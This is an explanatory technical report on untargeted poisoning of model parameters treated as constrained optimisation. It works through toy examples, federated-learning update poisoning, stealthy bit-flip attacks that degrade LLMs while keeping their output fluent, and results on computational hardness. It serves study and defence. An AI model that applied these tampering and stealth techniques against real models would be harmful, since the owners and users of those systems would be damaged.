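# Untargeted poisoning attacks on model parameters as constrained optimisation

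## What is untargeted poisoning of a model's parameters?

Untargeted poisoning of a model's parameters is an attack in which someone alters the numbers inside a machine-learning model so that it makes mistakes, without caring which mistakes. The attacker usually also wants to alter those numbers as little as possible, because small changes are easier to make and harder to notice. These two goals conflict, so researchers mostly treat the attack as a constrained optimisation problem, in which they optimise for one goal under a constraint on the other.

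### A classifier small enough to compute by hand

Suppose a classifier receives each picture as two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and must sort it into cat, dog or ship. For each class it computes a score from two weights and a constant, the bias:

- cat = 1.0·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0
- dog = 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.5
- ship = −0.5·x₁ + 1.0·x₂ + 0

Those nine weights and biases are the model's parameters. The letter θ denotes the full list of them. Large modern models have billions of parameters.

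For a picture of a cat with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the classifier's raw scores, called logits, are 2.5, 2.0 and 0.0. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, so it gets this picture right, but only narrowly. Its margin, γ, is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, which here is 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) uses the same definition. A large margin means a confident prediction, and a negative margin means an error. These definitions also apply to language models, which compute a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

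Training needs a finer measure of error than right or wrong. The softmax function first turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The cat picture gets 59% for cat, 36% for dog and 5% for ship. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is about 0.52 here. The loss is zero when that probability is 100% and grows without limit as it approaches zero.

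The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that give how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. For cross-entropy, the slope at each logit is the predicted probability minus the true one, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows. At the cat logit that is 0.59 − 1 = −0.41. The first cat weight multiplies x₁ = 2, so its slope is about −0.82. Raising that weight slightly therefore lowers the loss. Training moves parameters against the gradient to reduce the loss, but an attacker who wants errors can move them along the gradient to increase it.

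### Why one changed weight can affect every input

An attacker could also alter the picture and leave the classifier unchanged, which NIST (2025), the standards agency of the United States, calls evasion. NIST uses "data poisoning" for tampering with training examples and "model poisoning" for taking control of the model and its parameters. Data poisoning also changes the parameters, but indirectly, because the training algorithm determines what effect the bad examples have. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes the attack's aim as inducing a parameter vector that broadly lowers the model's usefulness.

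A doctored picture spoils the prediction for that picture only. A doctored weight takes part in the computation for every picture, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, call the "global effect" of changing parameters. Lowering the first cat weight from 1.0 to 0.7 does this to three pictures:

| Picture (x₁, x₂) | True class | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
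| A (2, 1) | cat | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| B (3, 1) | cat | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| C (0.5, 1) | dog | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The model now classifies picture A as a dog. It still classifies B correctly, but by a very small margin. The margin for C is wider than before, because lowering the cat score can only help a dog picture. Only a picture with x₁ = 0 would keep all its logits unchanged. In a deep network, a change to an early weight can also disturb much of what the later layers compute, because each layer feeds the next.

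The loss on picture A rises by 0.29, from 0.52 to 0.81. An estimate based on the gradient alone would have been 0.24, because a slope is exact only for vanishingly small steps.

The global effect helps an attacker who wants errors everywhere but hinders one who wants only a few particular errors. Zhao and colleagues wanted particular errors, so they required the other images to keep their labels, because a fall in accuracy would have revealed the attack. This is an example of a stealth constraint, a requirement that the change go unnoticed.

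### Two meanings of "untargeted"

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model's predictions are wrong, whichever wrong labels result, while a targeted attack must make chosen inputs produce chosen wrong outputs. In the small classifier, an untargeted attack on picture A must make the model label it as anything but a cat, which requires closing a gap of 0.5. A targeted attack that makes the model label it as a ship must close a gap of 2.5.

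This definition doesn't specify which inputs the model must get wrong, which has caused much confusion in the literature. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017) separated this question from which wrong label the model must give. "Attack specificity" describes whether the attack aims at a particular set of samples or any sample, while "error specificity", a term they introduced, describes whether it aims for a particular wrong class or any wrong class. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) kept both terms in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, their survey of more than 100 papers on data poisoning.

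Without that separation, "untargeted" can mean that every input on a given list must receive some wrong label, or that accuracy must fall across all the inputs the model will meet. *T-BFA* (2020) pursues the accuracy goal by trying to reduce the model to random guessing, which is 10% accuracy on the ten-class image collection CIFAR-10, with the fewest changed bits. An attacker with a list can check that each margin is negative, but can only estimate accuracy across all inputs from a sample. The altered cat weight is a complete success if the list holds only picture A, but it leaves two of the three predictions correct across A, B and C.

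Papers on parameter changes still differ in what they call "targeted". In *Deep-Dup* (2020), a targeted attack causes errors on one chosen class of inputs, and any wrong label will do. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in nearly the reverse sense, where all prompts must end up in one class that the attacker has picked. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) points out an intermediate case, in which an attacker might lower accuracy for everyone except a small group of users, which starts to resemble a targeted attack. From here on, "untargeted" means that any wrong label will do, with "on given inputs" or "across all inputs" added where that difference matters.

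The attack's name is not settled either. Zhao and colleagues use "fault injection", a term from hardware engineering. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, use "parameter corruption", which covers ageing hardware and background noise as well as deliberate harm. *T-BFA* uses "adversarial weight attack", and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses "parameter poisoning" for small direct edits to weights. These terms overlap but are not equivalent, and some authors count data poisoning among them. In this report, "poisoning" means a deliberate change to the parameters themselves, during or after training, while tampering with training examples is always called "data poisoning".

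### Access to stored weights

Research on these attacks falls into two groups, according to how the attacker reaches the parameters. The first assumes that the attacker can write to the stored weights of a finished model. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) focuses mainly on a saved model file that someone edits before the system loads it, for example while it passes through an unsafe distribution channel. Hardware faults can also change weights in the memory of a running machine, typically by flipping a few of the bits that encode them.

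Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's structure, all its weights and where those weights sit in memory. The attacker can set any parameter to any value that the number format permits, but has no access to the training or test data. Zhao and colleagues adopt this full knowledge of the model, known as "white-box" access, as the most stringent standard for judging a system's robustness. It may overstate what a real attacker would know. Almalky and colleagues consider a "gray-box" setting, in which the attacker knows a language model's published architecture but has neither its weights nor its data.

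These attacks also assume that the attacker can write to the model's parameters. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports severe damage to image classifiers and language models from changing a few parameters, but notes that the attack may be weaker where only part of the model is writable, for instance because the operator has split the parameters into separate pieces.

### Access through federated learning

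The other body of research concerns attackers who take part in training. In federated learning, many participants (clients) train one model together while each keeps its data to itself. A client may be a phone or a whole organisation such as a hospital. Google has used the method for its mobile keyboard. Training proceeds in rounds, which Avent and colleagues break into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available clients. Phones may qualify only while they are idle, plugged in and on an unmetered connection.
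2. The selected clients download the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and computes an update, in effect a list of small proposed changes to the parameters.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them by an aggregation rule, the simplest being a plain average.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

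In 2019, Avent and colleagues roughly estimated that federated training on phones draws 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of a million to ten billion, and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Federations of organisations are far smaller, typically with 2 to 100 clients.

The server sends the shared model to clients, so an attacker who controls a client can see it. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes as standard a setting in which malicious clients may also coordinate and replace their honest updates with arbitrary values. Researchers call clients that can send arbitrary values "Byzantine". Shome and Eiers assume that the server is honest and that malicious clients are a minority. In their main experiments, 9 of the 25 clients were malicious.

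These attackers cannot write to θ directly. Suppose 25 clients take part, the server averages their updates, and the honest ones propose no change to the first cat weight. A lone attacker who asks for a change of −0.3 moves the weight by only −0.012. To move it by the full −0.3, the attacker would have to ask for −7.5, which a server could easily spot. Nine attackers acting together could achieve the same change by asking for only −0.83 each.

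How often an attacker can take part in training also matters. A server that samples a few thousand phones from hundreds of millions will rarely pick the same one twice, so an attacker with a single phone may get one chance or none. In a federation of ten hospitals, a single malicious member could take part in every round.

Clients can also poison their local data and then train honestly on it. This changes their update too, so Avent and colleagues class it as a special case of update poisoning. They conjectured that manipulating the update directly is provably stronger, but knew of no formal statement of this.

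### Objective, constraint and the size of a change

With either kind of access, the attacker chooses a parameter change, δ, which turns the original parameters θ into θ + δ. In federated learning, the attacker controls δ only in part. An optimisation problem over δ has an objective, which is the quantity to maximise or minimise, and one or more constraints, which are the conditions δ must meet. The feasible set contains every δ that meets them all. For instance, an attacker might maximise the loss over all changes no larger than a budget, ε.

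"No larger" needs a measure of size, and three are common. Take a change to three parameters, δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4).

- Its ℓ0 size is the number of changed parameters: 2.
- Its ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- Its ℓ∞ size is the largest single change, ignoring sign: 0.4.

The change (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) has an ℓ0 size of 3, an ℓ2 size of about 0.35 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.2. It is larger than δ in ℓ0 size but smaller in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ size. For a whole network, Evans and Tanner flatten all the weight matrices into one vector before measuring the change.

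The choice of measure should depend on what the attacker finds difficult. Zhao and colleagues count changed parameters because tampering with memory gets harder as their number grows, and use the ℓ2 norm when they want to keep the overall change small. Sun and colleagues combine two limits by fixing the size of the change and capping the number of parameters that can change.

Which attacks are possible depends on the measure. To make the model classify picture A as a dog by changing one parameter, the attacker must move it by more than 0.25, either lowering the first cat weight or raising the first dog weight. If the attacker changes all three cat parameters and all three dog parameters, a shift of just over 0.0625 in each is enough. Of these two changes, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows only the spread-out one, and an ℓ0 budget of 1 allows only the single large one.

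## How is the attack written as an optimisation problem?

The trade-off between causing errors and keeping the change small has three standard forms. With ‖δ‖ for the size of the change in whichever measure the attacker uses, they are:

- Budget form: maximise the loss L(θ + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Minimum-change form: minimise ‖δ‖, subject to θ + δ producing the required misclassification.
- Penalty form: minimise λ‖δ‖ + P(θ + δ), with no constraint. P measures how far the model still is from the required misclassification, and the attacker chooses λ, the weight on size.

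The budget form measures how much harm a change of a given size can do. Sun and colleagues use it to define a network's vulnerability as the largest rise in loss that a change of fixed size can cause. The minimum-change form, which Evans and Tanner study, measures how large a change is needed to cause a given error. The penalty form measures neither directly, but it is convenient because ordinary training software can minimise a single unconstrained sum.

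The loss in the budget form is an imperfect proxy for the number of errors. Suppose one change to the parameters cuts the correct class's probability to 0.1% on one picture and leaves it at 90% on another. This causes one error, and the average loss is about 3.5. A second change cuts both probabilities to 40% and raises a wrong class to 50% on each picture. This causes two errors, but the average loss is only 0.92. An attacker who maximises the loss would pick the first change, even though it causes fewer errors.

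### What counts as success

For a single input x, an untargeted attack must make the margin negative, so γ(x; θ + δ) < 0. For a list of inputs, every margin must be negative. For a required error rate ρ, the share of inputs with a negative margin must be at least ρ. This is easier than making every margin negative, because the attacker does not have to change the model's most confident predictions.

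Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, set the target error rate at the level of random guessing. Their attack on language models succeeds when accuracy falls below 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question, or below 50% on SST-2, where the model labels a sentence as positive or negative. They estimate accuracy from 100 examples.

A targeted attack instead needs the logit of one chosen class to exceed all the others. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), which deals with altered inputs, defines both kinds of attack by a set of allowed labels, which contains one label for a targeted attack and every label except the original for an untargeted one. Any change that meets the targeted requirement therefore also meets the untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted change is never larger than the smallest targeted change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses this when searching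 for small changes to inputs. Its attacks may steer towards a particular class, but they also succeed if they reach any other wrong class on the way.

Because the inequality is strict, no smallest change satisfies it. A margin of exactly zero is a tie, and an attacker who goes past the tie could always have stopped slightly closer to it. The usual solution is to calculate the smallest change that reaches the tie and treat anything beyond it as an error. When Evans and Tanner build a change to test their theory, they add 0.001 to push the prediction past the tie.

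### An example with three classes

Suppose the final layer of a network receives z = (3, 4) and computes logits of 10, 6 and 3 for three classes. The first class is correct and leads the second by a margin of 4. The attacker can change only the final layer's weights and wants the smallest ℓ2 change that makes the first two logits equal.

1. Adding (d₁, d₂) to a class's two weights changes its logit by 3d₁ + 4d₂.
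2. For a given length of (d₁, d₂), the effect is largest when the change points in the same direction as z. The logit then moves by that length times the length of z, which is 5.
3. The attacker should split the work equally, lowering the first logit by 2 and raising the second by 2. Each class's weights then change by a length of 2/5 = 0.4.
4. The total ℓ2 size is √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.566, or 4/(√2 × 5). Closing the whole gap through one class's weights would have cost 0.8.

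In numbers, the first class's weights change by (−0.24, −0.32) and the second's by (0.24, 0.32), which gives logits of 8, 8 and 3.

A tie with class three requires closing a gap of 7, which takes a change of size 7/(√2 × 5) = 0.990 and gives logits of 6.5, 6 and 6.5. The untargeted attacker chooses the smaller change, 0.566. An attacker who targets class three needs a change 75% larger. Evans and Tanner extend this kind of calculation to earlier layers, under further assumptions.

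### When a solution of one form solves another

If the budget form minimises the margin, the lowest margin in the example within an ℓ2 budget ε is 4 − 7.07ε. With a budget of 0.3, the margin is 1.88 and the prediction stays the same. With a budget of 0.6, the margin is −0.24 and the prediction changes. The margin reaches zero at a budget of 0.566, which is the solution to the minimum-change form. An attacker who can solve the budget form can therefore find the minimum change by trying larger and smaller budgets.

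Lorenz and Worliczek (2012) proved a general version of this in *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes*, in work on reconstructing hidden quantities from indirect measurements. In that field the three forms are called Ivanov (budget), Morozov (minimum change) and Tikhonov (penalty). If the budget form has exactly one solution, that solution is also the only solution of the minimum-change form, provided the requirement is set at the level the solution attained. Otherwise some other change, no larger, would do at least as well within the budget, so the budget form would have a second solution. The same argument works in the other direction.

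If the attacker requires only that an error occur, many solutions fit within a budget of 0.6, and most of them are larger than necessary.

A unique solution of the penalty form also solves both constrained forms, but for limits that the attacker did not choose. In the example, suppose the attacker minimises λ‖δ‖² + max(γ, 0). The second term, a hinge, equals the margin while the prediction is still correct and is zero from the tie onwards. With λ = 5, the minimum is exactly at the tie. With λ = 10, it is at a change of 0.354, which leaves a margin of 1.5. This change lowers the margin as far as a budget of 0.354 allows, and it is the smallest change that lowers the margin to 1.5, but the prediction is still correct. The minimum falls short of the tie whenever λ is above 6.25, a threshold the attacker cannot know without solving the problem.

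Evans and Tanner trained changes to one layer at a time in a five-layer network. Their loss was the cross-entropy towards the nearest wrong class plus λ times the squared size of the change.

| λ | Layers where the prediction changed | Example: size found against theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five | layer 2: 0.654 against 0.198 |
| 100 | layers 4 and 5 | layer 4: 0.110 against 0.104 |
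| 200 | none | layer 4: 0.090 against 0.104 |

The waste at λ = 1 probably occurs because cross-entropy keeps falling after the tie, so the optimiser continues past that point. A hinge loss would stop falling there. Zhao and colleagues use a hinge on the logits in their penalty form.

Going from a constrained form to the penalty form is less safe, because the penalty form can miss the constrained solution. Suppose only three changes are available, as might happen with flips of stored bits. A change of size 0 leaves a margin of 4, size 1 leaves 3, and size 2 leaves 0, which is a tie. With a budget of 1, the best choice is the change of size 1. The penalty form adds λ times the size to the margin, which gives totals of 4, λ + 3 and 2λ. The middle total is lowest only if λ is both below 1 and above 3, so no value of λ makes the change of size 1 the best choice.

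Lorenz and Worliczek give a smooth example of the same failure, and note that it largely disappears when the functions are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). *Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints* (2025) proves a stronger result for convex problems in which some point satisfies every constraint with room to spare. If the weight on hinge penalties is large enough, the penalised and constrained solutions are identical. The example behaves this way once the attacker has chosen class two as the rival. The result doesn't cover deep networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights. *Regularization of ill-posed problems with non-negative solutions* (2018) also notes that the three forms can stop being equivalent when the underlying model is nonlinear. The choice of form can therefore affect which attack the attacker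 finds against a deep network.

### What each measure of size stands for

The three-class example has a different answer under each measure:

| Measure | Tie with class two | Tie with class three |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 weight | 1 weight |
| ℓ2 | 0.566 | 0.990 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.286 | 0.500 |

The ℓ0 size represents the number of separate places the attacker must write to. It ignores how far each weight moves, so it is the same for both classes, even though raising one weight by 1 is enough for class two to tie and class three needs a rise of 1.75. An attacker who flips stored bits usually counts bits instead of weights, and the number format determines how far each flip moves a weight.

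The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single weight, and it suits an attacker who can alter every weight but wants each change to look like rounding error. The ℓ2 size measures the overall change across the weights. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* treats ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits together as models of small, widespread noise. It adds a category that none of the three measures captures, in which the attacker makes coordinated changes to a whole channel, filter or layer.

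Minimising one measure of the parameter change can increase another. Zhao and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, forcing it to give one image a chosen label while keeping its labels for nine others. Minimising the ℓ0 size changed 1,026 parameters, with an ℓ2 size of 863. Minimising the ℓ2 size reduced it to 393 but changed 1,431 parameters.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes also depend on the scale of a network's weights, which can change without affecting its predictions. Many networks use ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero and pass positive values through. If all the weights and the bias feeding such a unit are multiplied by 10, and its outgoing weights are divided by 10, every prediction stays the same. An equivalent edit to the incoming weights is then ten times larger in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but its ℓ0 size is unchanged. Comparing ℓ2 budgets between two networks can therefore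 mislead. Limiting each weight's change to a percentage of its own value avoids this problem.

### How a stealth constraint changes the problem

A stealth constraint removes some changes from the feasible set, so the smallest successful change can only stay the same or grow.

Evans and Tanner build a very strict constraint of this kind into their minimum-change form. They select some inputs of one class and specify the logits that the altered model must produce for every input. The highest logit must belong to another class on the selected inputs, and all logits must stay exactly the same on the remaining inputs. They then look for the smallest δ that produces these logits. The requirement on the selected inputs is untargeted because any wrong class will do, but the attacker has to fix exact logits in advance. Finding the smallest δ overall would also require searching over every acceptable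 set of logits.

In the three-class example, suppose the final layer also receives (4, 3) for another input, whose logits must not change. The change to each class's weights must then be at right angles to (4, 3). The original input has length 5, but its component in that direction is only 1.4, so the smallest change that reaches a tie rises from 0.566 to 4/(√2 × 1.4) = 2.02. If a third input, pointing in yet another direction, also had to keep its logits, no change to the weights would be possible.

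Preserving labels instead of logits restricts the attack much less. If the input at (4, 3) also belongs to the first class and has a margin of 5, the original change of 0.566 reduces that margin to 1.16 but doesn't change the label, so the constraint requires no adjustment to the attack.

Zhao and colleagues preserve labels, and their results show how much the number of protected images matters. They forced 16 images to chosen wrong labels and measured accuracy on 10,000 test images. These are 2019 results on small networks:

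| Images required to keep their labels | Accuracy on handwritten digits (99.5% before) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (79.5% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 984 | 96.9% | 76.4% |

Protecting a sample of images also protected most of the others. For attacks on one to four images of digits, the number of changed parameters tended to fall as the number of protected images grew. Extra requirements can't lower a true minimum, so the solver had probably missed smaller changes when it had fewer images to protect. Zhao and colleagues instead explain the fall by saying that a model with more labels to preserve must stay closer to the original. *TFL* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its attack aims for chosen outputs on selected prompts, and includes harmless queries in the objective to limit the damage elsewhere.

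An attacker who wants errors across all inputs can't use a constraint that preserves the model's predictions, and so has to hide something other than the loss of accuracy.

Guo and colleagues hide the change by requiring each altered weight to stay between the smallest and largest original weights in its layer. In a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.5 could become −0.5 but not 32,768. Under this constraint, flipping one bit cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's MMLU accuracy from 68% to 0%. Guessing would score far higher, and since answers had to match exactly, the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. A check on the range of the weights would miss the attack, but anyone reading the output would probably notice it.

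*SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that lowers a model's accuracy while keeping its text fluent. The usual objective of raising cross-entropy conflicts with this aim because it also raises perplexity, a standard measure of how unnatural a text looks to a language model, which is the exponential of the average cross-entropy. Xu, Peng and colleagues therefore replaced cross-entropy with a term that lowers the probability of the content words in the model's original answers, and added perplexity as a penalty. Flipping 50 bits in a Llama model reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65.7% to 7.6%, while the naturalness of its answers, rated out of 100 by another language model, fell only from 66.0 to 61.1. An earlier attack without the fluency term had reduced both to zero.

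An attack that escapes one check may not escape another. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) found that no family of backdoor attacks, which hide a behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off, left the smallest traces in all three of the inputs, the network's internal features and its parameters. Backdoors are a different kind of attack, but anyone who calls a parameter change "stealthy" should likewise specify which check it escapes.

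### Keeping accuracy while destroying robustness

Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to leave accuracy almost intact and still do damage. Their altered model labels ordinary inputs about as well as before, but makes mistakes when someone alters an input slightly. They use a budget form:

maximise accuracy(θ + δ) / robustness(θ + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

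One of Yu and colleagues' measures of robustness is adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that the model labels correctly under every alteration up to a given size. They say that the attack has two objectives, high accuracy and low robustness, and that they use a ratio of the two because the two-objective problem is difficult to solve. An attack that leaves 20% accuracy and 2% robustness gets the same ratio as one that leaves 80% and 8%, so in their experiments they count an attack as failed if accuracy drops below 90% of its original level.

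They also proved that such changes exist under certain conditions. The simplest theorem that covers a whole distribution of inputs concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and it assumes that:

- near every normal input, any two logits differ by less than some number A;
- for any two classes, each hidden unit's weights to those classes differ by more than c;
- for every normal input, at least a fraction η of the hidden units have outputs above b;
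- the normal inputs occupy a set whose dimension is lower than the number of input values minus the number of classes, m.

Let r be the largest allowed change to an input and ε the ℓ∞ budget for changing the parameters. If the hidden layer has more than 2A / (cη × min(rε/m, b)) units, some parameter change within the budget keeps accuracy at least as high as before. After that change, a normal input has a misclassified version within distance r with probability at least one half.

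The required layer can be very wide. With the illustrative values A = 10, c = 0.1, η = 0.5, m = 10, r = 0.031 and ε = 0.01, the formula requires about 13 million hidden units. Yu and colleagues argue that most networks can satisfy the conditions, because trained weights behave much like random numbers. The condition on c is harder to meet than they suggest, because it depends on the smallest difference across all hidden units, and the smallest of many random differences tends to shrink as a layer gets wider.

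Their theorems for deep networks require the network to be very deep rather than very wide. They assume layers of equal width, no biases, and several conditions on the network's gradients and internal outputs. Under these conditions, if the network is deep enough, some parameter change within the budget makes a gradient-based measure of robustness as small as the attacker likes without reducing accuracy. The conference version (Yu, Wang and Gao, 2023), which has the same title, also covers limits on the number of changed parameters.

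The experiments don't depend on these assumptions. Yu and colleagues attacked VGG19, an image classifier they had trained on CIFAR-10 to resist altered images. It started with 80% accuracy and 45% adversarial accuracy. When each weight could change by up to 10% of its own value, the attack left accuracy at 77% but cut adversarial accuracy to 8%. Random changes under the same limit left accuracy at 78% and adversarial accuracy at 34%. With a limit of 2%, the attack was barely more effective than random changes, leaving adversarial accuracy at 38% compared with 39%.

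## Why is the problem hard to solve exactly?

Ordinary software can quickly find an exact solution to one version of the problem. Exact solutions are harder to find when, as in realistic attacks, the attacker can choose among many wrong labels, change several layers at once, or flip bits that move a weight in jumps.

### The easy version

Suppose the attacker can change only the final layer, has a fixed list of inputs and has already picked a wrong class for each one. The earlier layers stay the same, so each input always reaches the final layer as the same list of numbers, z. For the wrong class j to tie with or beat the correct class t, the changes d must satisfy

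(wⱼ + dⱼ)·z ≥ (wₜ + dₜ)·z

where w stands for the original weights. The only unknowns are the changes, and no unknown multiplies another, so the constraint is linear. Twenty inputs give twenty constraints of this kind.

Changes that satisfy linear constraints form a convex set, meaning that if two changes satisfy the constraints, so does every change on the straight line between them. The ℓ2 size of a change is also convex, so a solver that can't improve its answer with a small step has found the smallest change that satisfies the constraints.

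With ℓ∞ size, the problem is a linear programme, which software can solve in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, applied this to a small classifier of handwritten digits. Its training data included 100 "watermarks", odd inputs with odd labels that let an owner recognise a stolen copy. Changing a single watermark's label to any other label took an ℓ∞ change of between 0.30 and 0.38, and changing all 100 took 2.18. Linear programming can also handle ℓ1 size, the sum of the absolute changes, if a few extra variables are added, as Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) note in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, although Goldberger and colleagues thought it could not.

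### Choosing the wrong labels

An untargeted attacker has to work out which wrong label requires the smallest parameter change. For one input and ten classes, the attacker can solve the easier problem, in which the wrong label is fixed, once for each of the nine wrong labels and keep the smallest change. In Goldberger and colleagues' tests on single watermarks, the wrong label requiring the smallest change was always the one the original model ranked second.

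With several inputs, moving each one to its runner-up class can require a larger parameter change than necessary. Suppose the attacker can change only the three biases of a three-class model, and two inputs both belong to class one. On the first input, class one's score leads class two's by 1.0 and class three's by 1.2. On the second, it leads class two's by 3.0 and class three's by 1.2. Moving each input to its own runner-up requires an ℓ2 change of 0.909. Moving both to class three requires only 0.849, because the same shift in the biases works for both inputs.

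The attacker therefore has to consider combinations of labels. For 20 inputs and ten classes, there are 9²⁰ combinations, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A computer that solved a million easy versions per second would need about 385,000 years to try them all. Good software can rule out many combinations without solving them, but it isn't guaranteed to rule out enough.

An attacker who alters the pictures instead of the weights doesn't face this combinatorial explosion. Each picture is a separate problem with nine options, which makes 180 problems in total. All inputs share the same weights, so an attacker who alters the weights has to solve for every input at once.

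The smallest untargeted change is never larger than the smallest targeted one, but it can take far longer to calculate. The conditions for a targeted attack are all linear, whereas an untargeted attack requires at least one wrong class to win, which makes the set of successful changes non-convex. For example, if two wrong classes each trail by 1, raising either logit by 1 produces a tie, but the midpoint of those two changes, raising both by 0.5, does not. This difficulty disappears with only two classes, because there is only one wrong class.

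### Choosing which inputs to spoil

An attacker who needs a certain error rate must also decide which inputs the model should get wrong. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 inputs out of 100.

The problem is hard to solve exactly even when each input has only one possible wrong label. Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002), in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*, study the underlying problem of satisfying as many linear inequalities as possible when they cannot all hold together. Checking whether all of them can hold takes polynomial time, but finding the largest number that can hold is NP-hard. No polynomial-time method can therefore find it in every case if P ≠ NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so many instances may be easy.

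*On the approximability of some NP-hard minimization problems for linear systems* (1995) notes that satisfying as many linear inequalities as possible remains NP-hard when every coefficient is 1 or −1 and every right-hand side is zero. Any such system describes an attack on a two-class, one-layer model whose inputs are lists of 1s and −1s, if the attacker can change the weights without limit. Each inequality holds when the model misclassifies the corresponding input, so causing as many errors as possible is NP-hard even for this simple model.

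Approximation helps to some extent, because a polynomial-time method can always satisfy at least half the maximum number of inequalities, as Amaldi and colleagues report. If the best attack spoils 900 of 1,000 inputs, such a method will spoil at least 450. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the maximum. The guarantee is worse for the number of inputs that stay correct, since under the same assumption no polynomial-time method can keep that number within any constant multiple of its minimum.

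The number of errors is also a poor guide for a step-by-step search. In the cat, dog and ship classifier, lowering the first cat weight from 1.0 to 0.76 causes no error on picture A, but lowering it to 0.74 causes one. The error count is flat on both sides of 0.75, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the weight. Attackers therefore usually maximise a smooth loss, even though it can favour a change that causes fewer errors.

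### Changing the fewest weights

Even the easy version becomes hard if the attacker wants the smallest ℓ0 size. Suppose a two-class model has six pictures to classify, each with a margin of 1 that comes from a feature unique to that picture. The final layer has no bias. Three other features appear in several pictures:

| Feature | Pictures that contain it |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 |
| Q | 4, 5, 6 |
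| R | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Changing a feature's weight affects only the pictures that contain the feature. The attacker can spoil all six pictures by changing two weights, those of P and Q. But an attacker who always changes the weight that affects the most unspoiled pictures will start with R's, and will then have to change the weights of P and Q as well.

Finding the fewest weights in problems like this is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. *On the approximability of some NP-hard minimization problems for linear systems* deals with the more general task of solving a linear system with as few nonzero variables as possible. For the NP-hard versions of that task, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within any constant multiple of the minimum unless P = NP.

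Fitting a regression with at most k nonzero coefficients, a related problem in statistics, is NP-hard, but *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya, 2019) reports near-optimal solutions for hundreds or thousands of variables. Large language models have billions of weights, so the comparison gives a sense of scale, although it is only an analogy.

### Changing earlier layers

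The constraints are no longer linear when the attack changes weights below the final layer. Take a network with a constant input of 1 and two layers of one weight each, so that its output is w₁ × w₂, and suppose a negative output is an error. Both weights start at 1. Changing them to either (−0.1, 1) or (1, −0.1) gives an output of −0.1, so both changes succeed. The midpoint, (0.45, 0.45), gives an output of about 0.2, which is not an error. The set of successful changes is therefore not convex.

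A search that proceeds by small improvements can get stuck at a solution that is not the best one. If the weights start at (1, 0.5), the smallest change that produces a tie is lowering the second weight to zero, a change of size 0.5. Lowering the first weight to zero also produces a tie, but that change has size 1. A solver that reaches this second solution will find no smaller change nearby that produces a tie, even though its solution is twice as large as necessary.

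Restricting the attack to one layer avoids products of unknown weights, but can miss a smaller change spread over several layers. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with a five-layer toy network, where the second output must exceed the first by 0.1. The smallest change to any single layer has an ℓ1 size of 2.21. They found a two-layer change of size 2.11, which moves an early weight by 0.01 to switch off a hidden unit and then moves an output weight by 2.1. They warn that this may not be the minimum, and a three-layer change is smaller. Also moving a weight in a third layer by 0.01 doubles the value that reaches the output weight, which then has to move by only 2.05, for a total of 2.07.

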